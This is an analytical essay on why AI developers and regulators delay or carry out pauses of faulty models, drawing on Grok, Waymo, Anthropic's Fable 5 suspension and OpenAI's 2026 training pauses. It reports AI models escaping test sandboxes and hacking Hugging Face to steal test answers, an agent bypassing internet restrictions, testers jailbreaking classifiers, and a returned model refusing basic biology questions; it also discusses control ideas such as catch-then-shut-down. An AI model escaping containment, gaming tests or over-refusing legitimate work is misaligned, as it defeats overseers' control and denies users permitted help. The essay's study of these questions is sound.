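The second incident was different because some users wanted the harmful output. In January 2026, people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Nolan (2026) reported on January 9 that researchers had found it producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. That day, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. According to DW, xAI said the limit was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. This argument is fair because payment helps identify users, but the person in the photograph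 suffers the same harm whether or not the user has paid, and the limit kept the feature available to the users who brought in revenue.

Five days later, xAI announced that nobody on X, including subscribers, could use the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries, according to LexisNexis. Even so, xAI said it would block users from generating such images of real people only where they were illegal, and The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that the new editing restriction was not yet working.

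A substitute does not help much when the fault is what users want. A safer image tool would satisfy users who wanted something else from Grok, but not those who wanted sexualized pictures. For those users, *s* is close to zero however good the replacement is. To some extent, users also wanted GPT-4o's flattery.

### Waymo's two suspensions

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has suspended its freeway service twice in one year. Its robotaxis first took passengers onto freeways in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Around that time, it was giving more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News, though most of these were probably on city streets.

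Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the rides resumed in late July. By then Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and changed the software that recognizes construction zones, according to *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026).

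The repair did not fix the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day.

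Waymo therefore gave up more than the order required, withdrawing freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. A company determined to protect every source of revenue would have kept those routes open. But the same software drove the cars in every city, so a crash in Phoenix a week after the California order would have been very hard to defend. Waymo also had a substitute, since it could take passengers by slower roads. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that rides on city streets continued in all 15 of the company's metropolitan areas.

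The two suspensions are weak evidence that Waymo grew more attached to freeway rides. Waymo paused the rides itself in May and stopped in November only when the regulator acted, but it did not stop at the first sign of trouble in the spring either. Its federal recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. By November, Waymo may also have believed that the repaired software was basically sound. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which could reflect either honest confidence or the normalization of deviance.

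### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks.

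Testers quickly found ways around the safeguards. A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote on June 9 that his team had needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of testing, the team could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row. Researchers at Amazon separately got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings. Amazon sells Claude models and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, so it had a direct financial interest in keeping Fable 5 on sale.

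Before issuing any order, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or take it out of service, and he declined, according to David Sacks, a presidential adviser. Sacks had often attacked Anthropic in public, so his account calls for some caution. But *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites similar reporting by Politico that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily.

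The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. It did so before midnight, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

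Anthropic turned down a request but carried out an order within seven hours, so routine and technical difficulty cannot explain why it kept the model in service until Friday evening. If Sacks is right about the request, ignorance cannot explain much of the delay either, although Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The remaining explanations are the company's interests, Amodei's attachment to a launch he had just approved, and an honest belief that the danger was small.

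Anthropic later published evidence for that belief in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, removing Fable 5 would have prevented almost none of the harm that Amazon's method could do, because an attacker could have used another model. In the earlier comparison between waiting and removal, *H* was close to zero.

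But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had found. They do not establish how much damage the British team's method could have done with a model this capable. The refusal is reasonable evidence that Anthropic would not withdraw a flagship over a flaw it considered minor, but poor evidence of what it would do if its own staff thought the flaw serious.

### What customers lost in three days

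Customers had only three days to build software around Fable 5. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. If dependence came only from established routines, the withdrawal should have caused little protest.

The protest was immediate. By Sunday more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, had written to the government asking it to lift the ban. They complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the same outlet that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. In Britain, the MP Tom Tugendhat said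 that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

Some of these organizations had depended on the technology for longer than three days, because Anthropic had given selected partners an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April. They also had no equal substitute for it in the hardest security work. Others were probably objecting to losing benefits they expected, or to the idea that Washington could switch off a product without warning. It is unclear from the letter how much work had stopped.

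The direct loss of revenue was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Based on its stock market filing, its revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the suspension cost a tenth of that, which is only a guess, the total over 19 days was about $170 million. But investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A 1% fall in that valuation would have been more than 50 times the estimated lost revenue.

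Investors were therefore a bigger concern than customers, but it is hard to predict how that concern would affect a company's decision. Pulling Fable 5 voluntarily would have suggested that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, while a quarrel with the government suggested that officials could shut down its products at any time. Amodei could have cited the planned share sale as a reason either to refuse the request or to grant it.

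Reporters have written little about how Anthropic's staff divided over the order. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who speculated that employees worried about the dangers of AI might welcome it because it could slow development. If he is right, the company had internal constituencies on both sides.

### How Anthropic got the models back

On the night of the order, Anthropic publicly called it a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new model releases. Over the next two weeks, it reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passed those requests to Opus 4.8.

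The company also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, share information about serious misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes these security commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. Some of the commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing, so Anthropic gave up less than it might appear.

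On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 did not return until July 1. The Mythos 5 users were vetted, which lowered the risk, but they also had the least adequate substitutes, and some were part of the government that had issued the ban. Officials who withdraw a model can evidently face pressure from users in their own organization, much as company executives do.

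Fable 5 had changed when it came back. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days of its return that it refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before. A developer that expects a repaired model to be less useful has an extra reason to resist withdrawal, because it may never recover all the value it gives up.

### What less famous cases add

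Famous withdrawals may not be typical, so larger collections of cases are useful. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana (2024) studied 40 cases in which organizations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They found a common sequence: discovery of the problem, diagnosis, publicity, negotiation, the decision and the end of the system. Both the technology and the organization around it affected whether a campaign succeeded. But all 40 cases ended in abandonment, so they cannot show how often similar campaigns fail.

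*To Build or Not to Build?*, by Chappidi and Singh, examines a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and identifies 91 (4.3%) in which an organization had abandoned the system. Of those 91 systems, 77 were already in use. Many incidents call for a correction or an apology rather than removal, so the other 96% are not all cases of resistance.

Johnson and colleagues excluded systems that came back, which they call "reincarnated". By that rule, Tay and Galactica would count as abandoned, but Fable 5, Gemini's images and Grok's public replies would not. They also left out HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants but kept selling the software. Most of the famous AI withdrawals involved systems that later returned, so they were closer to pauses than to permanent removals.

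Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. They collected 12 cases of abandonment and 5 in which the organization continued even though the respondent thought it should have stopped. Tensions and changes of priority inside the organization contributed to 9 of these 17 cases. Such factors appeared in only 3 or 10 of the 91 cases in the public database (the study gives both figures).

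If internal politics matter in about half of all cases but appear in at most 11% of public reports, public accounts of the famous cases must often omit them. The comparison is rough because most of the surveyed projects ended before release, when there were no users to complain and money or technical problems were more likely to decide the outcome. The survey is also small, and people may remember the times a manager overruled them better than the times everyone agreed.

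The five continued projects are unlike the withdrawal of a commercial flagship, because the respondents thought their organizations should have stopped them before or during development. In one, the respondent had warned that a system for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client wanted an AI product. This is a small-scale case of resource dependence, in which the client's fee was the only revenue yet at stake.

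### Why the effect has no reliable estimate

Of the nine cases in the comparison table, two involved a government order, and in two others the company restricted the product without withdrawing it. The remaining five differ in nearly everything that could affect the decision, including the severity of the fault. Tay's abuse was offensive, while a robotaxi in a construction zone could kill a worker. If companies respond faster to severe faults, and free experiments have milder ones, a simple comparison would make revenue look less important than it is. It could also make revenue look more important than it is, because severe faults can take longer to investigate, as they may have for carmakers.

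Leaving out models that were never withdrawn is a bigger problem. Suppose companies find serious faults in 100 free experiments and 100 paid flagships. Within a week they remove 60 of the experiments and 10 of the flagships, and they never remove the rest. A faulty experiment is then six times as likely to be removed as a faulty flagship, but someone who studied only the removals would find that companies act equally fast in both groups and conclude that revenue makes no difference.

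With better records, researchers could estimate a daily hazard rate, *h*, for the withdrawal of faulty models, as Carpenter and Lewis did by the year for the closure of government agencies. A simple model is

*h* = *h*₀ exp(*a* log *R* + *bN* + *cS*),

where *h*₀ is a baseline rate, *R* is the model's daily margin, *N* is 1 if the company has no substitute and 0 if it has one, and *S* is the severity of the fault. Resistance based on revenue would make *a* and *b* negative. If *b* were −0.7, for example, the lack of a substitute would cut the daily chance of withdrawal in half. A common rule of thumb asks for about ten withdrawals for each coefficient, so this model needs at least 30, and more if the effect of revenue depends on whether a substitute exists. The faults that led to no withdrawal have to be in the data too.

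Companies could supply most of this data from their own incident logs. For every serious fault, the log would need to record when staff first recognized it, how many users and how much revenue the model had then, what substitutes were available, who proposed removal, who opposed it, and what the company did. People who do not know the model's revenue should rate the fault's severity, because the product team's rating could be influenced by what removal would cost.

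Comparing a company's responses to similar faults in the same model before and after its successor was ready would be especially useful, because the team and most of the customers stay the same. If the company tolerates a fault in May but withdraws the model over a similar one in July, a month after the successor passed its tests, the successor's availability was probably the reason. Researchers would still have to allow for the old model's falling use and for the possibility that the second fault persuaded people who had doubted the first.

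## Does a developer's reliance on its own models make pausing harder?

Staff, like customers, may have no good substitute for a model that has to be paused. Engineers and researchers at AI companies now use their employers' models to write code, run experiments and test other models. Few other industries rely on their own products in this way. GM's engineers did not need a Cobalt to investigate its ignition switch, and Boeing's did not need a 737 MAX to rewrite its software. An AI developer that stops all use of a suspect model takes a tool away from the people who have to find the fault and those building the successor.

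### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software in May. That share had been in the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code appeared in February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a widely shared post that had turned the 80% figure for code into a claim about engineers. According to The Decoder, engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's stock market filing later said that Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much per day as in 2024.

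Research is harder to count than code. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so errors in their judgment would affect it.

More code does not mean proportionally more research. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, used a standard economic formula to estimate how much total output rises with code output. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor of *M*, their total output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. For researchers who spent half their time coding, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the total output, and 45 times as much code gives about 6.7 times. Both results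 assume that today's lines of code are as useful as the old ones and no wordier, which is doubtful at 45 times the volume. They also assume that AI helps only with coding, which makes them too low. Some of the extra code may be waiting for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of the speed-up

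The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

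METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

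If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, putting its models aside would slow it by roughly 40%, from 2 times the old rate to about 1.2 times. The loss could be larger at first, because staff would have to return to methods they have stopped using.

Individual researchers would lose much more than 40% of their speed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on both training computing and methods, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone requires finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally in finding them, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so she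 puts the speed-up needed today at around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement between the two estimates is only mildly reassuring, because people who like a tool may overrate it and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check, midway through the review, of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. That check might have shown how much safety researchers in particular would lose in a pause.

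Anthropic may also have underestimated its models' contribution. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

### What a pause takes away

A pause in internal use takes away a tool the staff already have, while a pause in training only delays the next one. Some programmers already dislike working without AI. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reports that METR had to redesign a study of independent software developers because a growing number refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Lower pay may also have deterred some of them, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50 (METR,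 2026).

How much a pause in use would delay an investigation depends on how much of the work the model can do. Suppose that it speeds up a share *q* of the work by a factor *u* and does nothing for the rest, such as interviewing staff or waiting for a long test to finish. An investigation that would take one week without the model then takes

1 − *q* + *q*/*u*

weeks with it. If *q* is 90% and *u* is 10, this comes to 0.19 weeks, so an investigation that takes two weeks with the model would take more than ten without it. If *q* is only 50%, it would take less than four. An older model could make up much of the difference. One that did the same 90% of the work at five times human speed would bring the ten weeks down to about three.

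The delay therefore depends largely on how much better the suspect model is than its predecessor, as it does for customers. Falling back on the predecessor doesn't help if it has the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues warned that a developer may be unable to rule that out.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that copies of one AI model are much more alike than a company's employees are, so probably either all of them are plotting against the company or none are. If a few employees at a large company are spies, a manager can have someone else review a suspicious proposal, and the reviewer is probably honest. With an AI model, one suspicious copy may force the developer to stop using thousands of others. But for the same reason, the model would be of little help in investigating its own honesty, so staff who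 ask to keep it for that purpose are overestimating what they would lose.

### Would a developer stop using a model that tried to escape?

In 2024, Shlegeris argued that even a model caught trying to escape might stay in use. Suppose an engineer finds that a model doing routine research has tried to break out of the company's computers, and wants to shut it down. Colleagues answer that models do strange things all the time, and that this one may have misread its task or imitated a story from its training data. Ruling out these explanations could take months. Someone else points out that rival companies will carry on regardless. The chief executive may then decide that stopping would lose the company its lead without making anyone safer.

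Like NASA's booster engineers, AI researchers could sincerely find a separate cause for each odd transcript. Relying on the model gives them more reason to favor innocent explanations, because a pause would take away their main tool. It also strengthens the competitive argument against pausing. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is typical, rivals who kept using their own models during a one-month pause would make progress that used to take two months.

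Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* discusses how to limit the damage if a developer knowingly keeps using a model that secretly works against it. But Redwood considers it plausible that developers will behave better. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a simple rule, "catch-then-shut-down", under which a developer stops using any model it catches trying to escape, and notes that some readers will find this an absurdly weak thing to ask.

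Besides debating why the model tried to escape, staff can run tests. Shlegeris suggested in the interview that they vary the circumstances of the attempt, or let the model believe it has succeeded and watch what it does next. A model that had misread its task would probably behave differently from one whose goal was to escape.

There is also good reason to expect the opposite of what Shlegeris feared, because the people who use a model all day see its behavior first and understand it best, so they may be the first to demand a stop. Some of them joined the company because they worry about AI. They are also hard to replace, and resource dependence theory implies that executives will listen to people they depend on. By September 2026, several OpenAI employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*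 (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at an all-staff meeting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had to make such decisions several times in 2026. On July 21, it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a security test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). One was an unreleased research prototype, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released.

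On August 7, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On September 20, an agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said it first stopped that run and later decided to stop the rest (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*).

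The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) for the first two stops and on news reports for the third.

| | After the July breach | Training pause disclosed in August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Use of the leading models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
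| How long | Restricted code execution returned fairly quickly; many Astra jobs were still stopped on August 18 | Two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold on August 18 | 11 days at most, ending October 1 |
| What changed before work resumed | Stronger isolation of jobs from the internet and from one another | Attack tests on the research environments; wider monitoring | Blocks on the gap; no live internet access in frontier training; other safeguards |
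| Products in service | GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available | Unaffected, since the models were unreleased | ChatGPT and the API kept running |

OpenAI describes each pause as a company decision and does not name who made it. Altman said publicly that the July breach had forced a training pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The dates are somewhat unclear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts only two pauses in development, in July and September, so the two-week pause that OpenAI described in August had probably begun in July. He also reports that OpenAI decided on the wider September pause only hours after a disclosure on September 25. If so, that pause lasted about six days.

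None of these pauses took a product away from customers. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, states that the September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the public API. OpenAI had released Astra by then, and customers were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It did so because it was short of computing power, not for safety reasons. Since paying customers were already waiting for that computing power, pausing training may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time.

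After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype model and cut off researchers' access to it, but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. The company assured the public that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part in the attack, which did not rule out a model it had already released. The economic view would predict this difference in treatment, since only GPT-5.6 Sol had customers. The difference can also be defended on technical grounds. The prototype was the more capable model, and OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its models. A model that breaks the rules in a hacking test may be safe enough in a chat application, where it has different tools and safeguards.

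### How far the pauses test the two arguments

The July breach went further than the case Shlegeris described, because the models actually got out. OpenAI stopped the work even though the breach had an innocent explanation, since the models had apparently escaped to get a better test score rather than to be free. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have dismissed the incident as one strange transcript. An attempt that only OpenAI's staff knew about would better show whether the company is willing to pause.

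The September incident comes closer to that, because OpenAI's own monitoring caught the agent and the incident was less serious. According to 北京商报, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run, giving up work it had already paid for. People who escalate their commitment tend to avoid doing that. But the company was under outside pressure that week. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites.

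The September pause, like the stop after the July breach, took leading models away from OpenAI's own researchers. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, confirms that internal use resumed along with training on October 1. No published account describes staff asking for exemptions or an earlier restart. However, the September ban covered only tool use by the most capable models, so staff presumably still had older ones, and everyone could expect the interruption to be short. How people react to losing a favorite tool for six or eleven days is weak evidence of how they would react to losing it for six months.

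Competition did not prevent the pauses either. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI described its August measures, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. OpenAI had still paused for two weeks. But Anthropic took some similar steps after its models escaped from test environments in three cases. 北京商报 reports that the company paused nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Executives at both companies could evidently overrule product teams for a short time.

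The way OpenAI restarted the work shows clearer signs of reliance. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first, which suggests that the stop had delayed the people it was meant to help. It also used its strongest models to attack the repaired environments and find remaining gaps, so making these models safe to run depended partly on running them. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Once they do, a company that stops all its models will also stop much of its defense, and staff who argue for keeping some running will have a stronger case.

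OpenAI's new monitoring procedure partly addresses the problem of innocent explanations. Reviewers are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so a plausible excuse is not enough to keep a model running. The company has also built a central halt system, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues.

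### Employees who want a way to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warn that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. According to Nolan, they ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people deliberately slow that development.

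This is good evidence that AI companies have an internal constituency for slowing down, and that it includes some of the people who rely most on the models. Anthropic's June report had already both disclosed how much code Claude wrote and called for a verifiable way to pause worldwide. But the statement's signers did not ask any company to slow down now, and they did not commit, even conditionally, to stop work themselves. They want the option of pausing later, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

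Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so employees at either company risked little by signing. Signing was more awkward at Meta. On the day the company's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talking too much about doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

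Critics suspected that the large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected more simply that "they could just stop". This is a fair point about the chief executives who signed the statement, especially as OpenAI had already shown that a company can stop some of its work alone. It is less fair to most of the other signatories, who can refuse to do their own work or resign but cannot halt a training run. Some went further than the statement, including Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who said that companies must coordinate to slow the race for people to survive.

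Someone can support a joint pause but oppose a pause by their own company alone without contradicting themselves. If every company stopped using its best models at once, and each could verify that the others had done so, no company would gain an advantage over its rivals. That would remove one of the two reasons Shlegeris gave for carrying on. The researchers investigating the fault would still have to work without their best tools, but they would have more time.

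## Can authority fixed in advance overcome the resistance?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted a way to slow down in place before it was needed. A single company can also prepare by deciding before a launch who may stop the model and on what evidence. Stop authority is the recognized power to halt or withdraw a product without the consent of those who run it. How much it would help depends on why the company would otherwise keep a faulty model, since a rule that restrains a proud executive does not help when the executive never heard about the fault.

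### A remedy for each explanation

| Obstacle | Remedy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Executives defend a launch they approved | A trigger for removal, agreed before the launch | The same executives change the trigger |
| A unit protects its targets | A safety officer with no revenue targets | The officer needs the chief executive's agreement |
| Warnings go unnoticed | Incident reports that go outside the product team | Nobody recognizes the fault, or staff fear reporting it |
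| Removal would lose revenue | A fallback model, and contracts that allow sudden withdrawal | The fallback has the same fault |
| Staff have no routine for removal | Regular rehearsals | The rehearsals leave out the flagship |

The earlier comparison of waiting with removal showed that a company should remove a product once the probability *p* that it is harmful exceeds *L*/(*H* + *L*), where *H* is the harm a bad product does in another month and *L* is the loss from removing a harmless one. Suppose executives agree before a launch that *H* is $40 million and *L* is $10 million. The trigger is then a 20% chance of harm, and nobody can raise it later by arguing that the loss from removal would be larger than they had thought. They can still argue about *p*, so it helps to base the trigger on something staff can count, such as dangerous answers in a fixed sample of conversations. A trigger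 also makes removal less embarrassing for the executive, who is keeping a promise.

A safety officer can resist a product team more easily if neither their pay nor their promotion depends on the model. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer and the chief executive together make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An officer who needs the chief executive's agreement lacks stop authority in the strict sense. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group advises and company leaders decide.

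Aviation has a good example of independent reporting. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of confessing to the FAA, which can punish them. AI laws have begun to require reports from companies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists several deadlines. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Deadlines help less when staff are slow to admit that an incident has occurred, as at GM, which took about 20 months to report under a rule that allowed five working days.

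Suppose a flagship model earns a margin of $10 million a day, and each year there is a 5% chance that the company will have to withdraw it for 20 days. Without a fallback, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A fallback that keeps 90% of the margin would save $9 million of that, so the company could justify spending about $25,000 a day to keep an older model ready. At the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier, that pays for only about 350 processors. A company that counts only its own losses may keep too little in reserve, because it ignores the harm to users that easier removal would prevent.

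### What developers have promised

Most leading developers have published conditions under which they would halt deployment or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development.

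The deployment conditions mainly concern unreleased models. A company promises not to deploy a model if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. No customer depends on an unreleased model, so these promises are weak evidence of what the company would do about a model already in use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their conditions since 2023.

| Date | Company | Condition for stopping |
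|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities |
| December 2023 (draft) | OpenAI | Develop no further a model whose risk stays "critical" after safeguards; deploy none whose risk stays "high" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Same commitment, but staff must argue that a model is far enough below the danger level, in place of fixed tests |
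| April 2025 | OpenAI | Deploy no "High" model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; require safeguards for a "Critical" model during development too |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues |

Anthropic's first policy required the company to "temporarily pause training" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits unconditionally to the industry-wide measures. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies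 would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or one that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up is close to that doubling. But with several companies near the front and safety hard to prove, neither situation looks likely soon.

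In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, and a preset trigger is useful only if it takes away some of the company's discretion over whether to pause.

The timing of two revisions to Anthropic's safety policy illustrates the problem. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic decided that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of outsiders getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it published a rewritten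 policy. Both changes may have been right on their merits, since old tests do go out of date, but Anthropic moved its triggers just as they were about to become burdensome.

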